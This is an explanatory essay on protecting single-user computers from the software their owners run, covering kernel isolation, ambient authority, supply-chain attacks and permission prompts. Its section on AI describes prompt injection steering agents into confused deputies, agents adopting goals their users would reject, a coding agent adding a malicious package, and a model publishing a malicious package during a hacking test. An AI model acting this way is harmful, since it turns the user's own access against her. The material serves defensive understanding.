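# Security on single-user operating systems: untrusted software, kernel-level protection and AI agents

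## What does a single-user operating system protect, and from whom?

An operating system is the software that shares a computer's processor, memory and storage among programs. Most personal computers run Microsoft's Windows, Apple's macOS or Linux. All three have user accounts and can keep one account out of another's files. But most personal computers have only one user, so separating accounts protects much less. A program the owner installs usually runs with all of the owner's access, whoever wrote it and whatever it does.

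### Kernels, processes and accounts

The kernel is the core of the system and runs with full hardware privilege. *xv6* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2025), a textbook built around a small teaching system modelled on Unix, explains that each running program is a process with its own memory. The processor runs the process in a restricted mode, where it can compute but cannot access the disk directly or read another process's memory. To open a file, the process makes a system call, which causes the hardware to raise the privilege level and jump to a fixed place in the kernel. The kernel does the work or refuses, and the process continues in restricted mode. If the process tries to execute a privileged instruction itself, the processor transfers control to the kernel, which can terminate the process.

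This design treats every ordinary program as potentially hostile. According to the xv6 guide's *Security Model*, kernel designers must assume that a process will do all it can to damage the kernel and other processes. By contrast, they assume that careful, well-meaning people wrote the kernel code, although researchers keep finding flaws even in mature kernels such as Linux.

None of this determines which files a process may open. The teaching system, for example, isolates the memory of its processes but does not distinguish between users. Cox and his co-authors point out that, in Unix terms, everything on it runs as root, the administrator account that traditional permission checks do not restrict.

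Accounts came from time-sharing, in which many people worked at terminals connected to one machine because computers were too expensive for any other arrangement. Ritchie and Thompson (1974), in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, presented it as an achievement that Unix could run on hardware costing as little as $40,000. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, a paper on the earlier system Multics, notes that people sharing a machine often had different goals and answered to different authorities, and would use the same system only if each could be independent of the rest. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, wrote that the original purpose of protection was to keep one user's malice or error from harming others. A user could destroy another's data, read it without permission, or use up the disk or the processor, with a crash as the extreme case. The system also needed protection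 from its users, because anyone who could alter the kernel could remove everyone else's safeguards.

Unix met these needs with a simple mechanism. Each user had a number, each file carried its owner's number, and one special number, the "super-user" or root, was exempt from the checks on files. In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) wrote that Unix had not been developed with security in mind "in any realistic sense", and called the notion of a super-user a blemish on any protection scheme. He added that his own installation had not yet faced malicious users.

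### One owner, one account

On a personal laptop with only one user, the valuable data all belongs to one account: documents, photographs, cryptographic keys, the browser cookies that keep the owner logged in to her bank and email, and the tokens that give access to her cloud services. Restricting root access mostly protects the operating system itself, which she can download again.

In October 2020, Georgi Guninski remarked on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, that reading a home directory might reveal more than root could learn from the system's configuration files. He added that Debian 10, a widely used Linux distribution, left home directories readable by other accounts by default. The list's moderator, Solar Designer (2020), in *major changes if gnu/linux dominates the desktop and/or mobile market?*, agreed that this default was wrong and thought it easy to change.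 He considered it a harder problem that the major Linux distributions, when used as single-user desktops, did not isolate the user's applications from one another.

Krstić (2007), in *One Laptop per Child security*, announced Bitfrost, a security design for the cheap XO laptop that One Laptop per Child (OLPC) intended for schoolchildren. The OLPC specification starts from the observation that file permissions had hardly changed since 1971. They protected a user's files from other people but not from her own programs. The specification's example is the Solitaire game that came with Windows. The game doesn't need the network, the camera or the user's documents, but an attacker who took it over could use it to delete those documents, listen through the microphone, collect website passwords and send e-mail in the user's name.

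Krstić's specification traces this to 1971, when programs rarely reached a computer unless the account's owner brought them on punched tape or typed them in. Users trusted the code they ran, so it was reasonable to give it full access to their account. That describes the practice fairly, but in the same year Lampson observed that every reason for protecting users from each other applies just as strongly to programs. He was thinking of errors spreading through large systems, and of programs that a customer could call but not read. Unix still kept the user as its unit of protection, and so did its descendants.

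### How a program reads Alice's key

Suppose Alice's account has the user ID 1000, and she installs a small command-line tool for renaming photographs. Her home directory has a folder named .ssh that contains her private SSH key, which she uses to prove her identity to remote servers. She has set the key file's permissions so that only its owner can read or write it.

1. Alice types the tool's name. Her shell, the program that reads typed commands, makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces its own contents with the tool's code. The new process inherits the number 1000. As Stanford CS155's *Security Principles and OS Security* puts it for students, a command runs "with all of your privileges".
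2. The tool makes the system call to open the key for reading. It supplies the name of the file and the kind of access, and no password or permit.
3. The kernel follows the path one directory at a time. At each, under the rules in the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the process needs permission to search. Alice's processes have it all the way down.
4. At the file, the kernel compares the user number of the process with that of the file's owner. Both are 1000, so the owner's permissions apply, and they include reading.
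5. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file, and the tool reads the key into its memory. Ordinary file permissions do not stop it from sending a copy over the network. Unless Alice has locked the key with a passphrase, whoever receives the copy can log in as Alice.

If Bob, whose user number is 1001, had run the tool from his own account, the kernel would have denied it access to Alice's .ssh folder. That check protects Alice well from Bob, but not from a tool she runs herself, because the tool acts as her. Tightening the permissions does not help either. She could remove her own right to read the key, but a file's owner may change its permissions, so the tool could restore that right. Engineers call this discretionary access control (DAC), in which the owner, and any program the owner runs, can set the rules. Under mandatory access control (MAC),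 the system enforces rules that the file's owner cannot waive.

The tool exploited no flaw and never became root. A thief who wants only Alice's key doesn't need to break into the kernel or get around it. Most of the attacks in Tampere University's *Attacker model*, a page from a course on operating systems, do one or the other, through malicious drivers, tampering with the startup process, memory errors, or information that leaks through the timing of shared hardware.

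### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The tool had what security researchers call ambient authority, meaning access that a program has only because of the account it runs under, without anyone granting it for the task. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define the term as authority that its user exercises but does not select. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed through. Their example is the Unix call for opening files, in which the program presents no credential and the request succeeds or fails.

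They also explain that the list of who may use each file names accounts because administrators can keep track of people far more easily than of processes, which appear and vanish by the thousand. As a result, all processes running under an account get the same access to a file.

Unix contains part of the alternative. If Alice types a command that feeds the file notes.txt into a program through standard input, her shell opens the file and passes the program a file descriptor, which gives access to only that file. Miller and his co-authors consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to "capabilities", unforgeable references that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. On an ordinary desktop this doesn't make Alice any safer, because the program can still open all her other files by name.

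Ambient authority is also a risk with programs that are not malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the time-sharing company Tymshare some eleven years earlier. The staff had modified the compiler to record which features of the language people used, and had given it permission to write any file in its home directory, SYSX, so that it could store these statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

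Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, because some users might have good reason to write in that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy concluded that capabilities were necessary. With them, the user could have made the compiler write to the billing file only by giving it a reference to that file, which the user did not have.

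Alice's photo tool is a Trojan horse, not a confused deputy. Hardy called this the companion problem, in which she gives the program her authority by running it. The distinction matters because the obvious remedy, installing only honest software, does not solve the compiler's problem.

### Five ways in which software can work against its user

The clearest case is a program written to steal or destroy. Bitfrost required programs to declare at installation which permissions they needed. Krstić expected malicious programs to request every permission, so he made certain permissions mutually exclusive.

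An attacker can also hijack an honest author's program before it reaches the user, by getting into the author's account, the machine that builds the program or one of the program's components. Updates then deliver the attacker's code to people who chose the program for good reasons. Solar Designer raised this problem even with Qubes OS, which runs programs in separate virtual machines (simulated computers). If many of these share one set of installed packages, a malicious installation script in any package can take control of them all after a restart, including those where nobody ever runs the packaged program.

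An honest program that hasn't been tampered with can still have a flaw that an attacker can exploit through its input, such as a doctored document or a malicious web page. Krstić called such software "circumstantially malicious". In 2007, he argued that most malicious software first got onto machines this way, which made it especially important to protect honest programs. His remedy suits these programs because their makers can give up unneeded access in advance. The makers of Solitaire, for example, know that it doesn't need the network.

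It is less suited to a program that works as designed but serves its maker's interests over the user's, for example by collecting her contacts or recording her habits. Tymshare's statistics on language features were an early, mild example. Bitfrost relied on the idea that benign software does not misrepresent its purpose when the user installs it. But a company can ask for Alice's contacts without lying, by building a feature that uses them and openly requesting permission.

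The newest case is the AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools. Other programs, at least in principle, follow code fixed in advance, but an agent's next command depends on what it has just read, so neither its maker nor Alice can list beforehand the files it will open. In prompt injection, a web page or file contains text that steers the agent into serving someone else. The agent is then a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, using Alice's authority to carry out a stranger's request. The security company Semgrep warned in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that agents would multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". Even without an attacker, an agent may reason its way to a goal, or to a reading of her request, that Alice would reject.

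To the kernel's check on Alice's key all five look alike: a process with the number 1000 requests a file that belongs to 1000.

### Two boundaries

Whether a personal computer is "secure" therefore depends on the security boundary in question. McVittie (2020) distinguished the boundaries between accounts, including those between ordinary accounts and root, from the boundaries within a single account, which separate applications from each other and from the user's desktop.

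The boundary between accounts and the boundary between applications each have their own trusted computing base, meaning all the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the boundary between accounts, that base includes root, any user equivalent to root, and some system-wide services. For the boundary between applications, it also includes the desktop programs that draw Alice's windows, handle her sound and carry messages between her applications. A flaw in one of these programs can expose one of her applications to another without exposing Bob's files.

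The photo tool did not cross the boundary between accounts, which is the only one on a traditional Linux desktop. Android also separates applications, but Solar Designer pointed out that the owner loses full access to the device and cannot even install a file manager that sees every application's files. He wanted both isolation and full control. Without separation between applications, the boundary between accounts is also weaker. In a passage that McVittie quotes, Solar Designer proposed treating a desktop account as equivalent to root for security purposes if its owner ever uses it to reach root, as most owners of a Linux machine do.

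The usual way to protect a user from a program she runs is a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on what that program can reach. McVittie described how Flatpak, a Linux system for packaging applications, makes a sandbox bearable to use. Alice's trusted desktop displays the window in which she picks a file, and only that file becomes visible to the application, so picking the file also grants access to it. But he said a sandbox cannot be a meaningful boundary for file managers, development tools and system administration tools, because it would defeat their purpose. The user in effect has to trust these programs. An AI agent that edits code and runs commands on Alice's machine is a development tool, and it may be an administration tool as well.

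## Why can users not vet the software they install?

A program that Alice installs can do almost anything she can, so her safety depends on choosing programs well. She might read the code, scan it with a tool, refuse suspicious permission requests, or leave the checking to somebody she trusts, such as a software distributor. Each method stops some bad software. Careful distributors have the best record, but attackers have got past them too.

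### Too much code to read

Most software consists largely of other people's code. A programmer who needs a common function adds an existing package, called a dependency, which often has dependencies of its own. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) found that installing an average package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2025) by Black Duck, a company that audits software, counted an average of 911 open-source components per application. The sample isn't random, since many of the audits concern companies that are about to be bought, but it gives the order of magnitude.

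Suppose a program and its dependencies contain 10 million lines of code, and a skilled reviewer can read 200 lines an hour carefully enough to notice something hidden. Reading it all once would take 10,000,000 / 200 = 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A reviewer ten times faster would still need two and a half years, and the next update would change the code.

Suppose a program has 1,000 dependencies and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an attacker hijacks it. If the hijacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1000, or about 9.5%. In reality they are not independent, because one maintainer often controls many packages and a stolen account exposes them all. For the same average risk per package, this clustering makes hijacks less likely in any given year but more widespread when they happen. A hijack harms Alice only if she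 installs the bad version before someone removes it, so her risk depends on how quickly attacks are detected as well as how many there are.

### What one program can find out about another

A computer can read a program faster than Alice can, but no checking program can establish everything about what software does. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about questions of the form "does this program ever do X?" It shows that if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program.

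No checker can always determine whether a program will send Alice's SSH key to a stranger. If one could, it could also determine whether any harmless program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends the key, and check whether the new program sends it, which happens only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether P finishes for every P.

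The theorem doesn't make scanning software hopeless. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it allows one that is right about nearly all the programs people write, or one that rejects whatever it can't prove harmless, including some good software. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but they have too many possible states for anyone to search. It also limits only prediction, so the kernel can still refuse a request for the key without having known that the request would come.

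Fred Cohen reached a similar result for viruses in *Computer Viruses* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. If a perfect virus detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector finds it clean. The detector would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave, so no detector can be perfect. This result also allows for imperfect detectors, and antivirus products routinely recognise known viruses.

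Cohen's experiments are more relevant to Alice. With permission, he hid a virus in a useful program for displaying Unix files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials, he gained full rights over the system in less than an hour. The virus spread because other users ran the program with their own access.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading the source code would not settle the matter even if Alice had 25 years to spare. What she runs is a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. Thompson's attack goes as follows:

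1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this. So the attacker adds another change: whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary, and deletes both changes from the source.

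The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler inserts the attack into every login program and compiler it builds. Thompson concluded that people can trust only code they have written entirely themselves.

David A. Wheeler later showed that this was too pessimistic by working out a test for hidden code in compilers, which he called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the second result with the suspect binary. If the build process always gives the same output for the same input, any difference points to hidden code. The test misses hidden code only if both compilers contain the same attack. But a match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to judge the source.

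### Three attacks and who noticed them

xz is a data-compression library found on nearly every Linux system. In March 2024 a database developer noticed that SSH logins on his test machines used too much processor time. A login attempt that should have failed after 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the cause was malicious code in xz itself, which interfered with the way the SSH server checked keys.

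Most of this code sat in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged test files. The line that activated it appeared only in the source archives that the project released. *Security Alert* (2024), a blog post, dates the two affected releases to late February and 9 March and points out that inspecting the repository would have revealed nothing wrong. The code took effect only if someone built xz as a Debian or RPM package. The usual SSH server doesn't use xz, but Debian and several other distributions had modified the server in a way that loaded the xz library.

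The backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, found it because it was slow. He thought the person who committed the code was more likely to be involved than to have had their computer broken into. The account, under the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful work for more than two years, so if Alice had looked into who maintained xz, she would have found what looked like a diligent volunteer.

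Shai-Hulud, which attacked npm in September 2025, was a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. According to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), it used a standard npm feature that lets a package run commands on the user's machine right after installation. The commands searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, and the worm used any publishing tokens it found to put infected versions of the victim's packages on npm. It reached more than 500 packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. ReversingLabs, also a security company, traced the first infected package to the evening of 14 September. It detected the worm the next day, the same day the company Socket disclosed it.

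In 2026 a descendant of this worm defeated one of the main defences the software industry had been building. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs its first hours on 4 August. At 09:02 UTC someone in control of the maintainer's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, added two malicious files to keyv, a storage library downloaded more than 150 million times a week. The attacker included a fake test to make the addition look intended, and deleted the test 21 minutes later. At 09:35 the project's own automatic release process built and published the new version.

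Because the release process was genuine, the package carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of its source and build process. Likhith points out that such a record shows which source went into a package but cannot show that the maintainer approved it. Users received a new version with the same library code as the previous one, plus two extra files and an instruction to run one of them before installation finished. Because the library code was unchanged, reviewing what it did would have revealed nothing.

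The first public alarm came at 10:17, 43 minutes after the release, and npm restored the older version about an hour later. By 13:20 the worm had spread to 444 packages and 2,212 versions. Microsoft listed SSH keys, command histories and cloud configuration files among its targets on a developer's machine. Alice could have been at risk even if she had never heard of keyv, because two of the other hijacked packages are part of ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript. The download figures do not measure the number of victims, because automated systems fetch the same packages repeatedly and only those who installed a new version in those hours ran the malicious code.

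Automated monitoring detected ChainDrop early. StepSecurity, the company that published Likhith's analysis, flagged malicious releases within minutes of publication, and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* describes an alert from a similar tool. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in reporting such successes, but the public timeline broadly supports their accounts.

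Other attacks lasted much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious npm packages, the first of which was published in August 2023, three years before the report. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes an attack from June to December 2025 on the servers that delivered updates for Notepad++, a popular Windows text editor. Vanderlee and Carrera find that attacks on open-source packages tend to be discovered sooner than attacks on a single vendor's update system, which are rarer and often aimed at a few chosen victims.

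This difference matters for the simplest advice to users, which is to wait before installing anything new. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend waiting at least 24 hours. That would have protected Alice from ChainDrop's version of keyv and from the March 2026 hijack of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads. npm removed the malicious axios versions within three hours. Waiting would not have helped with xz or Notepad++, and it also postpones urgent security fixes. It can work without other users being harmed first, because monitoring companies can examine a new release without using it for real work.

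Toolmakers have started to build in such precautions. Dependabot, a service for programmers, now waits three days by default before proposing an update. Since July 2026, npm's installer has run packages' installation commands only if the user allows them. That would have blocked ChainDrop's main route. An attacker can still put malicious code in the library itself, and that code runs as soon as a program uses the library.

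### Asking the user

Many systems ask the user before giving a program access to something sensitive. Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested how well this worked on Android, which then listed an app's permissions before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

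Android later began asking for permission when an app first needs access. Studies since then have measured different things, so they do not strictly replicate earlier work. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) had 36 people spend a week using phones modified to record each time an app used protected data. When the participants were later shown some of these occasions, 80% said they would have blocked at least one, and together they would have blocked more than a third. So people have preferences about access, even if they ignore a list of permissions.

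*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao et al., 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Participants were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. They denied requests about half as often when the app gave an explanation. The finding about expectations is encouraging, but the one about explanations is less so, because the app's maker writes the explanation and a dishonest maker can write a convincing one.

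AI agents request permission far more often than apps do. Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, originally required the user's approval for every file change, command and network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to them as they saw more.

A 93% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests. The figure doesn't show how often users approve harmful requests, which one would need to know to judge whether the prompts work. The evidence on attention is more informative, though Anthropic gives no measurements for it. Its experienced users let the agent proceed without asking roughly twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it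 more often in the middle of a task. This suggests that they had replaced approving individual actions with watching the agent and stepping in.

Asking for consent does not protect even a careful user if the attacker's code runs before the user answers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that attackers could exploit before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a programmer downloaded a project whose settings file contained an attacker's command, and Claude Code ran the command at startup, before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask first. ChainDrop's author still planted such settings files in the projects it infected, presumably expecting people to say they trusted the folder.

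### Letting someone else check

Users who can't judge software themselves can choose who judges it for them. Schwartz (2020), who helped maintain Arch Linux, made the case for Linux distributions in *Re*, a reply to Guninski on the oss-security list. In a distribution, a small group of known people selects popular programs, looks them over and supplies the binaries. They can check the original authors' signatures. With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary, so outsiders can verify that a maintainer has not slipped something in. Schwartz thought that people who stayed with official sources had little chance of installing outright malware.

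He did not extend this to every way of installing software on Linux. He wrote that someone who runs "npm install theworld" is no better off than someone using a smartphone app store, which relies mostly on automated analysis to check millions of submissions. He also did not claim that vetting could prevent flaws in honest programs.

The record mostly supports him. Anyone can publish on npm and PyPI, Python's equivalent, and the attacks of the past two years have concentrated on such registries. Vanderlee and Carrera cite an Open Source Security Foundation count in which the number of malicious packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Nothing comparable has happened in the official collections of the large distributions.

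xz came closest. Debian's maintainers accepted the backdoored version into the distribution's development branch, and Freund at first suspected that someone had compromised Debian itself. But most of the distributions that had taken it in had done so only in pre-release versions. Their users were safe largely because stable distributions adopt new versions slowly, which has the same effect as the waiting period that npm users now have to arrange for themselves. It was not because a maintainer had read the code and objected. Debian 13, released in 2025, contains 69,830 packages, and the project has roughly a thousand official developers. At about 70 packages each, they cannot read everything they distribute.

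Intermediaries can also add flaws. In 2006 a Debian maintainer removed a line from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, because it caused warnings in a testing tool. The change, which no one noticed until May 2008, left so little randomness in the keys that an attacker could try them all.

Reproducible builds can expose malicious code added during compilation, but not code that was already in the source. In 2020 Russian spies broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and changed its software during compilation, leaving the company's source clean. An independent build from that source would have exposed the difference. But everyone who built xz from the released archive would have got the same backdoor, and the attacker behind ChainDrop changed keyv's source before the build began. Reproducible builds therefore protect less as attackers move from the build to the source.

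App stores check far more software than distributions do, and they too reduce the risk, but they don't eliminate it. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias et al., 2021) analysed data from 12 million Android devices. Google's Play Store, the store with the best defences, accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of installations of unwanted apps, a category that includes malware and aggressive advertising. An installation from anywhere else was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to be unwanted as one from the Play Store, though some of this difference may be because people who use other sources are less cautious.

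Apple's reviewers have also missed attacks. In 2015, copies of Apple's programming tools with malicious code added circulated in China. Honest developers used them, and the tools inserted the malicious code into their apps, much as Thompson had described. According to company e-mails from a later court case, about 2,500 such apps passed review and reached 128 million users. In 2020, Apple's notarization, an automated check for Mac programs sold outside the store, approved widespread adware.

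Software from a trusted source can also be malicious. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported that attackers had put backdoors into 32 npm packages published under the official name of Red Hat, one of the largest Linux companies. *When Trust Becomes the Attack Vector* (Jamodkar, 2026) described how the official download channel of the text editor EmEditor delivered a malicious installer to selected visitors. Attackers also compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this exposed a publishing token, and that malicious versions of two popular Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx, followed. Joe Desimone of Elastic, who had used LiteLLM, recalled that the malicious versions stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

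Alice should follow the advice to use official sources because it makes attacks on her rarer. But it doesn't limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and developers in particular can seldom follow it completely, because much of what they need is only on npm or PyPI.

### What AI changes

AI removes most of the first obstacle. Language models process text in units called tokens. If a line of code is ten tokens, a program of 10 million lines is 100 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, a model could read in the whole program for about $300, and one reading could serve every user.

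*Shifting the Lens* (Zahan et al., 2024) tested how well language models detect malicious code, using 5,115 npm packages, of which 2,180 (43%) were malicious. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, found about 95% of the malicious packages, and 99% of the packages it flagged were malicious. Today's models are much better, but very few packages in an actual registry are malicious. If one release in 10,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 75 false alarms for each real attack. A monitoring company with staff to investigate them could tolerate this, but Alice would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

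An attacker can also use the same models. Before publishing, she can test her package on the likely reviewers and revise it until they pass it, or include text meant to mislead them. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that generative AI was already changing what malicious packages look like. For now, defenders seem to be getting faster. Elastic says it caught an attack on another Python package six minutes after publication.

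AI agents also increasingly choose what to install. Vanderlee and Carrera mention a case in which North Korean attackers uploaded cryptocurrency-themed packages and a coding agent helped add one to a legitimate trading project. A person who approves such a change may never have heard of the package. Agents can also create malicious packages themselves. Sharma (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Incident* that a Claude model published one on PyPI during a test of its hacking skills. Within an hour, 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner.

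Malicious software is only part of the risk, because some AI models can find exploitable flaws in honest programs. Anthropic held back one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because of the damage it could do. This led one programmer and system administrator to reconsider his own habits that year. He had been installing software from many sources, under an account that could become root without a password, on the same computers that held his employer's secrets and his money. It had never caused him trouble, but he now guessed that such a model could find serious flaws in more than 1% of the programs on his machine, and that criminals would have similar models within a year or two.

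He decided to distrust amateurish software and obscure sources, to install a firewall that prompts him before a program connects to the internet, and to sandbox risky programs where he could. He worried about programs written by people with little money for security, often in their spare time. He was not worried about large companies, which could use the same models to find and fix their flaws first. He expected most popular software to become safer than before, after a period that might be "pretty bad".

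## Why enforce protection in the kernel, and what does it cost the owner?

Since Alice cannot keep all bad software off her computer, she needs something that limits the damage once it runs. Many security engineers want the kernel to do this, for the following reasons:

1. Some of the software people install will be hostile, or will become hostile when an attacker hijacks it.
2. A hostile program can skip, alter or imitate any check that runs with the program's own privileges.
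3. A check that covers only some routes to a file does not protect it, because a hostile program can take another route.
4. Therefore the check must sit where the program cannot reach it, and every access must pass through it.

The hijackings of xz and keyv are evidence that hostile software will get in. A program can also defeat the checks that run beside it, but the reason takes more explaining.

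### Checks that a program can get around

Suppose the maker of Alice's photo tool adds a function that prompts her before the tool opens anything outside her Pictures folder. An attacker who hijacks the tool can delete the function. If the prompt comes instead from a shared library through which programs normally open files, the tool can bypass the library and make the system call itself. A separate guard program that runs under Alice's account and keeps its rules in her home directory is also vulnerable. The tool has the same user number, so it can rewrite the rules, terminate the guard, or show Alice a window that looks like the guard's and collect her password.

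In *The Inevitability of Failure*, Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998) at the US National Security Agency (NSA) called such attacks tampering, bypassing and spoofing. They criticised the industry for putting its security into browsers, encryption software and firewalls while neglecting the operating system underneath. They wrote that even a careful and knowledgeable person on a single-user system was no longer safe, because documents and web pages had begun to carry code.

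An access check can be split into a decider, which works out the answer, and an enforcer, which carries it out. The enforcer has to cover every route to the data. The decider can be a separate program, provided the operating system stops other programs from changing its rules or posing as it. So a system process outside the kernel can keep the record of what the owner has allowed, as long as the kernel protects that process and its files from the owner's other programs.

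Ordinary file permissions can't provide this protection, because Alice's photo tool can change them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) points out that whether someone could ever read a file depends on who has access now, who can change that access, who can decide who may change it, and so on.

Loscocco and his colleagues therefore wanted mandatory rules, which only a policy administrator can change. On a personal computer, the administrator may be Alice herself. They would give her two roles, so that a program she starts in her everyday role cannot change the policy. To switch roles safely, she needs a trusted path, a way to communicate with the system that other programs cannot imitate or activate.

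The kernel can keep control of the programs it runs because the hardware supports it. In the simplest arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the processor has a register that holds two numbers, a base and a bound. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the running program can use memory locations 40,000 to 49,999, and the hardware rejects any other address. A program that could change these numbers could use memory outside its range, so the processor allows changes only in privileged mode, which is reserved for the supervisor, the forerunner of today's kernel. Modern processors use tables of memory pages instead of one pair of numbers, but they protect those tables in much the same way.

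### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic statement of the argument. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, so Anderson's panel had to assume a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. A hostile program on Alice's computer is in the same position as that user.

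The panel's answer was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- No program can tamper with it.
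- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson considered the size limit as important as the other conditions. Every known attempt by testing teams to break into a system had succeeded, but he pointed out that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the testers might have missed something. He applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined a user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check while the supervisor worked on the program's behalf. The supervisor therefore had to count as part of the checking mechanism. With its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

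The kernels of mainstream desktop systems are far larger. The Linux source code passed 40 million lines in 2025. Much of it supports hardware that any one computer lacks, but the rest is still far too much for anyone to verify completely. So although the check has to be in the kernel, it may not work, and a program that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to switch it off. Anderson also thought that adding protection to an existing system had little chance of making it secure, but macOS and Linux got most of their defences against a user's own programs that way.

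Because there was no method for building flawless systems, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles. One of them, "complete mediation", says that the system should check every access to every object, and that designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Unix takes one such shortcut by checking permissions when a program opens a file but not at each later read. A program that already has the file open therefore keeps its access after the owner withdraws permission.

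"Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small so that it's easier to inspect, because a flaw that allows too much doesn't show up in normal use. "Fail-safe defaults" means listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. If a file the program needs is missing from the permitted list, the program breaks and someone complains, but perhaps only an attacker notices when a file is missing from a forbidden list.

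"Least privilege" requires every program and every user to run with only the privileges their job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with shared machines, but a traditional desktop breaks this principle when it gives the photo tool all of Alice's access.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that the principle of least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not been widely adopted.

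### How the layers combine

Unix-like systems already had owner permissions, and their developers mostly added new controls on top. In Linux this began with a presentation by the NSA in March 2001. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, says that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, responded by describing a general framework he would consider accepting. It would let different security modules plug into the kernel, so he did not have to choose one project's rules for everybody. The framework became part of the mainstream kernel in 2003.

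With several controls in place, the system allows an access only if every layer that applies allows it:

allowed = owner permissions AND system policy AND sandbox AND consent

System policy here means the rules that protect the system from all programs, a sandbox is a set of limits on one program, and consent is any approval the system requires from the user. A layer that doesn't apply is treated as allowing access. If A is the set of files Alice's account can open and S is the set a program's sandbox permits, the program can open only the files in both sets, A ∩ S. Adding another layer can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

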